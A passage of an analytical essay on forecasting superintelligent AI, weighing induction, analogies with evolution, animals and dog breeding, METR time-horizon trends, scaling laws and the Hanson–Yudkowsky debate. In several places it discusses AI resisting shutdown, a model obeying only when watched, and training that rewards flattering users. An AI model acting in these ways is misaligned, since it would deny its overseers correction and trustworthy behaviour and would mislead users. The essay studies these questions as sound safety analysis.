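| It will stop when told to | Training that makes weaker models obedient also works on stronger ones | Open to question |
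| It will resist being switched off | Capable systems tend to protect themselves, whatever their goals | Disputed |

This makes the forecaster's disagreement with her colleague easier to work on. They can look for evidence about the facts in the last two rows instead of adding more cases to their records. For example, they could train a series of increasingly capable models in the same way and see whether obedience changes as capability increases. That would not settle what happens far beyond the last model, but it would be more relevant than another hundred tests of the first one.

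If nobody can find a fact that licenses either inference, Norton's theory implies that the evidence supports neither conclusion yet, not that the two are equally likely.

### Van Fraassen and things that nobody can see

Norton thinks science gives us good reasons to believe in things we cannot see. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen is more cautious. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he defends constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only for theories that are correct about everything observable. On this view, if you accept atomic theory, you should believe what it implies about melting metals and glowing gases, including those nobody will ever examine. But you can use the theory and design experiments with it while leaving open whether atoms exist.

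Van Fraassen calls something observable if a person could perceive it with unaided senses from the right place. Jupiter's moons qualify because an astronaut who went there could see them without a telescope, whereas nobody could see an electron from anywhere. An electron can leave a trail of droplets in a chamber of vapour, much as an aircraft leaves a trail in the sky, but we can see the aircraft as well as its trail, and we can see only the electron's trail.

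Scientific realists are philosophers who think that successful science gives us good reason to believe in unobservable things. One of them, Grover Maxwell, argued that there is no sharp line between looking through a window, through spectacles and through a microscope. Van Fraassen replied that a distinction can be useful without being sharp, just as we can tell day from night even though dusk is neither.

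Ian Hacking gave a better argument for trusting microscopes. Technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until nobody can read it, and make a tiny metal copy. Through a microscope, we see the same grid and letters. It would be strange to doubt that the tiny grid looks like this when people deliberately made it that way.

Realists also point to Jean Perrin, who in the early twentieth century compared more than a dozen ways of estimating how many molecules there are in a fixed amount of a substance. The methods drew on evidence as varied as the jiggling of grains in water and the blue of the sky, yet they gave roughly the same answer. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no molecules. Van Fraassen can reply that the agreement shows only how well the theory fits what we observe, and that not every regularity needs an explanation. Few physicists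 would find that satisfying. He also takes a large risk himself, because believing that a theory is correct about everything observable means believing it about countless things that nobody has observed. He answers that taking this risk does not oblige anyone to take the bigger one of believing what the theory says about unobservable things.

His caution makes little difference to forecasts of what an AI will do. People will be able to read a superintelligence's messages and watch any machines it controls. This behavior is observable even though it has not happened yet, so a constructive empiricist can believe a well-supported forecast of it, just as they can believe a forecast of an eclipse.

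Suppose someone explains an AI's resistance to being switched off by saying that it wants to keep running. Engineers can print out every number stored in the system, but they won't observe a want among them. A constructive empiricist could still use the idea of wanting to predict what the AI will do next, as chess players do when they say that a program wants their queen, without deciding whether it really wants anything.

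But sometimes two explanations of a model's behaviour also predict different behaviour. We could use a hidden camera to distinguish a model that obeys because its makers built it to obey from one that obeys only when someone is watching. So even a constructive empiricist has a reason to care which explanation makes the right predictions.

### Stanford and theories that nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford raises a different worry. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, as a doctor does when she rules out measles and concludes that a patient's rash must be scarlet fever. This works only if the right answer is among the explanations considered. Stanford argues that in fundamental science it usually was not. Scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as their own did and that later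 scientists accepted. He calls these theories unconceived alternatives.

One of Stanford's main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin suggested in 1868 that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass the parent's features to its offspring. Francis Galton tested the idea by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours and breeding from them. The young showed no sign of the foreign blood. Darwin replied that he had never said the particles travelled in the blood. According to Stanford, Darwin did not seriously consider that parents and offspring might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material, which the parent's body passes on but does not make. Biologists now accept an explanation of this kind.

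Newton's fourth rule, which is to ignore alternatives that have no evidence behind them, seems a weaker answer to Stanford's worry than to Cotes's invisible hand. Stanford cannot say what today's scientists have missed, but he has historical evidence that earlier scientists regularly missed something.

Stanford's argument is itself an induction, from past scientists to present ones. Some realists say this induction is unjustified, because today's scientists are far more numerous and have much better instruments, and so are less likely to overlook a good theory. Stanford answers that modern science may discourage unusual ideas, since researchers depend on their colleagues to approve their grants and papers. Both claims are plausible, and it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

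Other realists say that the successful parts of old theories tend to survive. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects, assuming that light is a vibration in an invisible substance called the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his equations. Stanford objects that these parts are easy to identify in hindsight. Many physicists of the time thought the ether was indispensable, so they would have trusted the wrong part.

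A theory's predictions may be good enough for forecasting even if its explanation is wrong. Einstein replaced Newton's force between bodies with the curvature of space and time, which Newton never imagined. Yet the two theories' predictions for the slow turning of Mercury's orbit differ by only about a hundredth of a degree per century, and an engineer can still use Newton's theory to calculate how a stone will fall. Near a black hole, Newton's theory fails badly. Similarly, a theory of AI behaviour could be wrong about why current models obey and still predict the next model's behaviour well. We should trust it less for a system far more capable than any we have tested it on.

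Stanford's worry applies most directly to arguments that list the possibilities and rule out all but one. Someone may say that a superintelligence must serve people, fight them or ignore them, and then rule out two of the three. But it might do what people ask in a way that slowly changes what they ask for, and there may be other possibilities that nobody has thought of. Once the system exists, people can watch it and may discover what their list left out. Scientists could take decades to correct Darwin's mistake about heredity, but a company has to decide whether to build a superintelligence while its list may still be incomplete.

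## Reasoning by analogy with evolution, animals and people

People can compare a superintelligence with something familiar even if they cannot list everything it might do. They have compared the training of AI models to evolution and dog breeding, and they have compared humans living alongside a superintelligence to chimpanzees and ants. Some comparisons are frightening and others comforting. Philosophers have developed ways to judge arguments from analogy, mostly by studying scientific analogies whose outcome we already know.

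### What makes an analogy good

In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann gave mice a new compound that he hoped would relieve muscle spasms. Their tails curved into an S, a reaction researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and eventually on people showed that it did.

The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in arguments like this. Horizontal relations are similarities between the two cases. For example, the new compound had a chemical structure similar to morphine's, and both drugs curled the tails of mice. Vertical relations hold within a single case. In morphine's case, tail-curling and pain relief are related because the drug's action on the nervous system causes both. Hesse thought a good analogy needs a causal vertical relation that could also hold in the new case.

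A likeness can weaken an analogy if it makes the conclusion less probable, though Philo, in Hume's *Dialogues*, holds that every loss of likeness weakens an analogy. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy is better evidence for life on ancient Mars, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

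Paul Bartha, who wrote that encyclopedia's article on analogy, requires a clearly stated connection, in the familiar case, between the known likenesses and the feature we want to infer. There must also be no known difference in the new case that would break the connection. He doesn't require the connection to be causal. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, including the crackling noise, the crooked path and the power to kill animals. He knew that pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, and in 1749 he suggested that it might attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve likenesses and the attraction. "Let the experiment be made," he wrote. An analogy can give us a reason to test an idea without making it probable.

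Norton holds that every induction relies on some fact about its subject, and he thinks an analogy is only as good as the fact the two cases share. Scientists judge an analogy by testing that fact, not by weighing likenesses against differences. In the 1930s, for example, physicists compared the nucleus of an atom with a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, and they assumed that something similar holds a nucleus together against the electric repulsion between its protons. They calculated that a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For the common form of uranium, the figure is 92²/238, or about 36, which is close enough to the limit to explain why uranium splits fairly easily. But the same model put the energy levels of a vibrating nucleus too far apart. An analogy can support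 one conclusion and fail for another, so we have to judge it separately for each.

Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones, but he objects that Norton's approach gives little guidance when the shared fact is unclear. The shared fact is usually unclear with AI, though Bartha's two requirements can at least help us look for it.

### Galileo's mountains on the Moon

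In *Sidereus Nuncius* (1610), Galileo Galilei described the Moon as he saw it through a telescope. The line between the light and dark parts was jagged. Bright points appeared in the dark part, grew for two or three hours and then joined the lit part. Small spots in the lit part were always dark on the side towards the sun, and they shrank as the sunlight advanced. He pointed out that on Earth the rising sun lights the mountain peaks while the plains are still in shadow, and he concluded that the Moon has mountains and valleys too.

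The connection in this case is that light travels in straight lines and solid things block it, so light reaches high ground first. Norton thinks this fact alone supports Galileo's conclusion and that the Earth was only a convenient example. Galileo could equally have mentioned a person turning to face a lantern, whose nose lights up first at the tip.

The same fact allowed him to calculate a height. Some peaks lit up while they were still a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the edge of the sunlight. He took the Moon's radius to be 1,000 Italian miles, so this distance was 100 miles. A ray that grazes the surface at the edge of the sunlight and carries on to the peak makes a right angle with the radius at that edge. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from the Moon's centre to the peak is

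√(1,000² + 100²) ≈ 1,005 miles,

which puts the peak nearly 5 miles above the surface. Galileo wrote only that it was higher than 4 miles, and Norton finds that this compares well with modern estimates.

Galileo also had to deal with a possible difference between the Moon and the Earth. If the Moon has mountains, its rim should look like a toothed wheel, but it looks smooth. He answered that many rows of mountains lie near the rim, and each row hides the gaps in the others. He added that a layer of vapour around the Moon might blur its edge. Norton notes that the vapour raised a new doubt, because the light that reaches the peaks skims the surface and passes through a great deal of vapour. The vapour might have bent the light and produced bright points where there were no peaks, and Galileo had to assume that it had not.

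He was less successful with the Moon's large dark patches. He wrote that if the Moon was another Earth, these would be its water, since seas look darker than land from a distance. They are plains of solidified lava. Many things besides water are dark and smooth, but it is hard to think of anything except a shadow that would move and shrink as the small spots did.

### Evolution and the training of AI

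Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, explains the comparison with squirrels. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, and it probably doesn't know that the nuts will help it survive the winter and breed. Natural selection favoured the urge because it worked, and an urge was much easier to produce than a brain that could plan for winter.

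A liking for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat well in their surroundings. After people invented foods like doughnuts, the same liking led them to eat badly. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares describes this as a small mismatch that grew large as technology improved. He expects something similar to happen with AI models that are helpful today.

Companies train AI models by a method called gradient descent. A program measures how far the model's output is from what the company wanted, then works out how a slight change to each of the model's billions of stored numbers would affect that error, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of repetitions the model performs well, but nobody has chosen what goes on inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the model will have picked up odd drives that happened to produce good results in training, and that these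 drives will produce very different results once it has more intelligence and options.

The analogy meets Bartha's first requirement because selection depends on results, and different drives can have the same results in one environment but different results in another. The same is true of training. If people reward a model whenever they rate its answers as helpful, a model that tries to help and a model that tries to please will get similar ratings. The If Anyone Builds It website blames this for recent models' flattery of their users. The point doesn't depend on evolution. For example, a school that admits pupils on their history marks can't tell from the marks which pupils love history and which study it because they fear their parents.

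The second requirement is harder to meet. Quintin Pope, who works on AI alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue what people intend), describes several differences between evolution and training. Evolution changes genes, which set up a brain and its way of learning but contain almost nothing of what the person later learns. Training by gradient descent directly changes the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Pope compares evolution to someone trying to make a plane land at a particular airport when they can only alter the shape of the fuselage before take-off.

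Pope also rejects the usual lesson of the food example. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a single system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Pope argues that a modern person's love of ice cream is a different case, because she learned to want it by eating it and enjoying it, rather than bringing habits formed in an ancient environment into a modern one. He concludes that developers should not reward an AI for doing bad things, though he admits that this is not easy, since they often do not know exactly what their methods reward.

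His other main objection is that our ancestors had no concept of passing on genes, so evolution could not give them a desire to do so. AI models learn about human values from the text they train on, so training can use a concept they already have.

The objection about food is only partly convincing. Newborn babies prefer sweet liquids, so evolution produced that taste fairly directly, and the taste stayed much the same while the food changed. There is also some disagreement about how different evolution and gradient descent are. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman points out that natural selection, under certain assumptions, changes traits on average in the direction that gradient descent would. But this similarity in how the two processes search doesn't address Pope's objection, which is about what they change.

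Pope's point about concepts is harder to answer. It removes one reason to think that training could not give an AI the goals its makers intend, but it does not show that training will do so. A system can understand a goal without adopting it, as when people who understand reproduction still use contraception.

The analogy therefore supports a warning that good behaviour in training does not show that a model has the goals its makers intended. A single clear case is enough to show that training can produce good behaviour without the intended goals, but we need experiments on AI models to learn how often this will happen.

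The analogy gives much less support to the conclusion that everyone would die. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book as arguing that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how selection or training produced it. If that is right, we cannot use the analogy to conclude that the mind will want something terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument beyond the examples of squirrels and doughnuts to show that most things a superintelligence might want would be disastrous for people.

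### Chimpanzees and people

Vinge compared the gap between superhuman minds and ours with the gap between ours and a chimpanzee's. People often use this comparison to argue that we could not predict or understand a superintelligence, just as no chimpanzee could have foreseen vaccines, however long it watched people.

To apply Bartha's first requirement, we need to know why chimpanzees fail. They might lack some ability that people have, or they might have the same abilities to a lesser degree.

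*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a 2015 post on a web forum about reasoning and AI, gives the first explanation and calls the analogy nonsense. It argues that people can reason abstractly with mathematical models, and that this ability is in principle completely general. Nobody can picture the eleven dimensions of string theory, but physicists can work out what follows from them. In the same way, we might reason about what a superintelligence would do without any feeling for how it thinks. If chimpanzees fail because they lack this ability, their failure is weak evidence that we would fail too.

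The post goes too far when it adds that nothing in nature has remained beyond human understanding once people had enough evidence. Whenever we fail to understand something, we can say we didn't have enough evidence, so no failure could count against the claim. An ability that is general in principle can also be far too slow in practice, as it would be if a person tried to work through Deep Blue's search on paper.

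The second explanation may also be partly right. Pope is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, but he thinks human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in size. If a larger brain of the same kind was enough to produce abstract reasoning, a still larger mind might have abilities we cannot imagine. But abstract reasoning could also be more like learning to read. Once people can read, they may still find some books very hard, but no book is closed to them in the way that every book was before. Nobody knows which comparison is better.

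Another difference is that the makers of a superintelligence could decide what it learns and keep records of what it writes, which would give them evidence about it that no chimpanzee has about us.

The analogy still makes it plausible that a much more capable mind would use methods we had not thought of. But like Finney's comparison with insects, it also allows simple predictions about such a mind, since a chimpanzee in a zoo can learn when its keeper brings food.

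### Ants and their human servants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers a much wider gap and asks instead whether we would know what to ask for if we could make a superintelligence do what we want. He imagines humans who serve ants according to the ants' own ideas of what matters, and writes seven short memoirs by such humans.

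In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so they can do nothing when an epidemic destroys the colonies. In the second, the humans have more freedom, and the result is worse. They get satisfaction from killing anteaters that are close to ants, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies.

Most of the other memoirs describe ways to prevent this, each with a drawback. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where to find food, but they cannot explain a fungus to them. Humans who may only act in ways an ant would recognise can lead infected ants away from the colony, but they cannot use a fungicide. Humans who must never alter an anthill fill other planets with scientists to protect the ants, but the ants can never leave the Earth. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out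 what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. Its members disagree, but it decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer admits that the analogy is imperfect. Ants could never have gained control of humans, and they did not build us, whereas people would build a superintelligence. He thinks these differences do not matter because he is asking what success would look like, not how to achieve it. That is reasonable, since a difference weakens an analogy only if it affects the connection the argument relies on.

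Like ants, we can only give instructions in terms of ideas we have. A town council in 1800 could not have made a rule about radio interference, but it could have banned all nuisances and left later councils to decide what counted as one, which no ant could do. We have general ideas such as harm and consent, and we know that there are things we do not understand. We could tell a superintelligence to explain its plans as well as it can and to avoid anything we could not later undo. Such instructions might deprive us of a great deal, just as the restrictions in the memoirs deprived the ants, but we would be in a better position than ants to choose them.

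Conitzer doubts that people could learn to understand everything important that a superintelligence understands. As evidence, he mentions that after a century, physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But they can use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions, so the example shows a limit on intuition more clearly than a limit on reasoning.

If a superintelligence had options as far beyond our ideas as fungicide is beyond an ant's, we would struggle to instruct it well even if it obeyed perfectly. That conditional claim still stands, but Conitzer assumes the gap will be that wide, and his story gives no evidence that it will. He suggests that many alignment researchers have a more modest system in mind, such as one vastly better than people at some things and worse at others.

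### Choosing a different analogy

It may seem that anyone can reach any conclusion if there are enough analogies to choose from. For example, people can compare a more capable AI with the products of evolution if they expect it to resist being switched off, or with a dog if they expect it to obey.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, compares training AI to breeding dogs. People turned wolves into dogs over about ten thousand years by controlling the conditions in which the animals lived and bred, much as AI companies control what their models learn from. Dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people without provocation.

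*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* objects to analogies in general, because they do not specify when the familiar case can guide us. It recommends experiments, and cites asteroid research as an example of how to study a danger properly. A reader replied that this was also an analogy, since it assumed that what worked for asteroids would work for AI. It is fair to object to analogies as evidence, but people also need them to decide which experiments are worth doing.

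We can limit the choice by comparing the causes at work in each case:

| Process | What it changes | How often | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Each generation | Having surviving offspring |
| Dog breeding | Genes | Each generation | Whatever the breeder wants |
| Human learning | Connections between brain cells | Throughout life | Largely what people are born to find rewarding |
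| Training an AI model | The model's stored numbers | At every training step | Whatever the company rewards |

Dog breeding is more like AI training than natural selection is, because someone chooses what counts as success. Human learning is a better match for AI training in what changes and how often. According to the reply about dogs, AI training combines the advantages of both, because developers don't have to wait for a lucky mutation and can reward better behaviour than human brains do, which often make bullying or cheating pleasant. That is true, but breeders and companies can reward only what they notice. A breeder who keeps the friendliest puppies may get dogs that love people or dogs that are friendly because they expect food.

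The best analogy can also change. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, argues that while people plan the selection of AIs, it need not favour selfish ones, even in a ruthless market. But the paper accepts that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. Natural selection would then be a closer analogy than dog breeding. Which of the two fits better therefore depends partly on who decides which AIs get copied, and people can investigate that.

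Even a close analogy can fail where it matters most. No dog has become more capable than its breeders, so we do not know whether a dog's friendliness would last if it did. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace people with more devoted owners. Humans did become far more capable than their ancestors, but nobody was checking and correcting their goals as this happened. A company could try to do that with an AI as it became more capable, and we cannot learn from dogs or human evolution how well it would work.

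## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

AI models have been getting more capable for years. Forecasters can test each new model, plot its score against its release date and extend the line. Applied to a growing girl's height, the same method would predict that she will be 2.6 metres tall at thirty, so forecasters also need some reason to think the trend in AI will continue.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

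An ordinary test stops being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly, which Sarma and colleagues say often happens within two years of a leading test's release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) explains that AI agents, models that use tools on a computer to carry out tasks, often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

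METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt most of the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, this is √(1 × 4), or two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and software scores the attempts.
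3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes through 50 percent.

One can write the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, a model would succeed 89 percent of the time on 15-minute tasks and 11 percent of the time on 16-hour tasks. It would reach 80 percent on tasks of half an hour.

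The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

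### From one hour to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and estimated a shorter doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept growing at its 2019 to 2025 pace, it would have been somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026,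 according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

To see how much the doubling time matters, suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and you want to know when a successor will reach 40 hours. That takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3, doublings. Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes another 5.6.

| Doubling time | From 1 hour to 40 hours | From 40 hours to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
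| 7 months | 37 months | 40 months |
| 4 months | 21 months | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | 19 months | 20 months |

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. For example, if everyone needed only half the recorded time, every horizon would halve, but the slope of the trend line would stay the same.

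An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope, though. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. The choice of tasks also affects the measured time horizons. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed.

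The newest models are the hardest to measure because a test can't show the limits of a model that passes its hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Below 30 minutes, a model's measured horizon could grow a lot without the model improving much.

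### Scaling laws

Scaling laws relate how well a model learns to what its makers put into training it. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its error on this task is low if it gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error falls in a very regular way as the model, its training text and the computing power all grow. For computing power C, the relation was roughly

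error = k × C^(−0.05),

where k is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. An error of 3.0 on the usual scale is equivalent to giving every correct word a probability of 1 in 20. Ten times the computing power would lower the error to about 2.67, or 1 in 14, and a hundred times would lower it to about 2.38, or 1 in 11.

OpenAI used this regularity to predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Engineers similarly calculate the strength of a long bridge, but they also know why steel behaves as it does. Researchers have some theories about why the error falls so smoothly, but no agreed theory of where it must stop.

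It is harder to predict what a model with a given error will be able to do. The error is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall a little without the model getting any better at chemistry. Some abilities also require many steps in a row. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Someone who tested only whole tasks might think the model had gained the ability suddenly.

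A trend in a particular ability can reverse. One test consists of questions about whether a person was right to take a bet with bad odds that happened to pay off. Models had done worse on this test as they got larger, apparently because they based their answers on the bet's result, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. Someone extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than they did.

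These laws also describe only part of how companies now train models. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a report that attributes the gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results. A law about predicting text does not show how much this method can improve models.

### Forecasting from a record of failures

Tom Davidson's method is meant for a hypothetical isolated person who learns little each year except that nobody has built human-level AI yet. It needs no test scores or training curves. In the simplest version, each year counts as one trial.

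After n failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2), so it would have given researchers in 1956 an even chance of building human-level AI within twelve months. Davidson replaced this with a probability f that the forecaster chooses for the first trial. The chance of success in the next trial after n failures is then

1 / (n + 1/f).

If f is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice for f was about 1/300, so after 65 years of failure, the chance of success in the following year is 1/(65 + 300), or 1/365. The chance of success within 15 years is 1 minus the product of the chances of failure in each year, or about 4 percent. Laplace's rule would give 19 percent.

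He called this a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability assigned before looking at certain evidence, and this one uses only a little information about how long people have been trying and how hard such goals usually are. To choose f, he considered how often researchers had reached other ambitious goals, including proofs of well-known mathematical conjectures. The answer depends largely on f. A value of 1/100 gives 8 percent over the same 15 years, and 1/1,000 gives about 1 percent. If f is 1/300, 65 years of failure only reduce the yearly chance to 1/365.

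The yearly news of failure also leaves out any progress short of human-level AI. The isolated person heard "not yet" in 1966, when a program could barely hold a conversation, and would hear it today from anyone who thinks human-level AI has still not arrived. Davidson also tried counting a trial for each small percentage increase in research effort or computing power, so that trials come faster when the field is growing quickly. This is better, but it still ignores what the systems can do. His method is most useful for checking a belief that human-level AI must be either impossible or imminent, before considering the other evidence.

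### Different curves through the same points

An extrapolation needs a curve as well as data, and very different curves can fit the same data. Suppose a capability starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that it equals 2^t after t years. Now suppose that it follows a logistic curve instead, which begins in almost the same way but flattens out at a ceiling of 1,000:

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t)).

| Years | Doubling every year | Logistic curve |
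|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the exponential and logistic curves differ by 3 percent, and few measurements of AI are precise enough to detect that. After ten years, when the logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling, the exponential is still only about twice as high. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned much more than a factor of two. After fifteen years the exponential is 34 times as high as the logistic curve.

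METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing, and a logistic curve fitted only to the early part of a trend could put the ceiling almost anywhere. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

The curve could also bend upwards. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only 70 months in total. The horizon won't become infinite in under six years, so this pattern would have to break down, but the horizon could grow very long before it did.

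Forecasters can do better if they know what is driving a trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing. A company that uses 1 percent of its computing power on something can increase that amount tenfold twice without buying more. After that, it can increase it only as fast as the total grows. METR's November figures did not yet show the slowdown, since doubling every 3.6 months is the same as growing tenfold in a year. But this argument helps forecasters work out when to look for a slowdown, which a logistic curve chosen for its shape does not.

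The vertical axis is also a problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same increase in temperature, a point on a test can represent different increases in capability. Suppose the share of questions a model gets wrong falls from 40 percent to 20 and then to 10 in successive years. Its score rises from 60 to 80 to 90, so its progress seems to be slowing. But the number of questions per mistake doubles each year, from 2.5 to 5 to 10, which is exponential growth. People should therefore agree on which quantity they mean before they argue about whether AI is speeding up. Hours are a sensible unit for someone who wants to know when a model can do a week's programming unaided, but they are less obviously the right unit for intelligence.

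### Past cases or present causes

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a group writing a school textbook. They estimated that they needed about two years. Kahneman then asked a member of the group who had seen many similar projects how long those took. The member said that about 40 percent of the teams had never finished, and the others had needed at least seven years. Kahneman's group took eight years to finish the book.

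Many forecasters advise starting from a reference class like this one before considering the details of the case. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this approach in a 2008 debate on how AI would change the world.

Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 1,000 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster and then about 67 times faster. A third change of that size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Even at that speed, Hanson expected many companies and countries to share in the growth, because earlier innovations had spread and no small group had kept all the gains.

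Yudkowsky thought this history was a poor guide because its main cause, the human brain, had stayed fixed. Farmers and factory owners improved their tools but could not redesign their brains. An AI that was good at designing AI could improve itself, and the improved version could do the same. He thought a single project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world in weeks or less.

Hanson replied that people had long used tools to make better tools, and computers to design better computers, without any one group getting far ahead of the rest. He also distrusted forecasts built on new abstractions that nobody had tested against familiar data. Yudkowsky answered that one can always find a set of past cases that looks superficially similar. People may expect AI to spread over decades if they class it with new technologies, or to take over the planet if they class it with the arrival of human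 beings.

Kahneman's story favours starting from past cases, but a textbook team resembles other textbook teams in most of the ways that affect how long a book takes. Hanson's reference class contains two events, and he needed a view about causes to decide that AI belonged with them. Norton would say that some fact has to justify that choice. Yudkowsky identified a real difference between AI and farming, but he had no measurements of how much each improvement would help with the next, so his account was compatible with either rapid growth or growth that soon tapered off.

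### Thorstad on runaway self-improvement

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than the average person. He is willing to suppose that AI can approach human intelligence, but he argues that nobody has given good grounds for expecting very fast growth to continue after that for long enough to reach those levels.

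Thorstad compares this assumption with a 1960 forecast of the world's population. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and the forecast fitted the accelerating growth with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. There are now a little over eight billion people, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find, because people find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but companies kept up that pace only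 by spending far more on research, which became eighteen times less productive.

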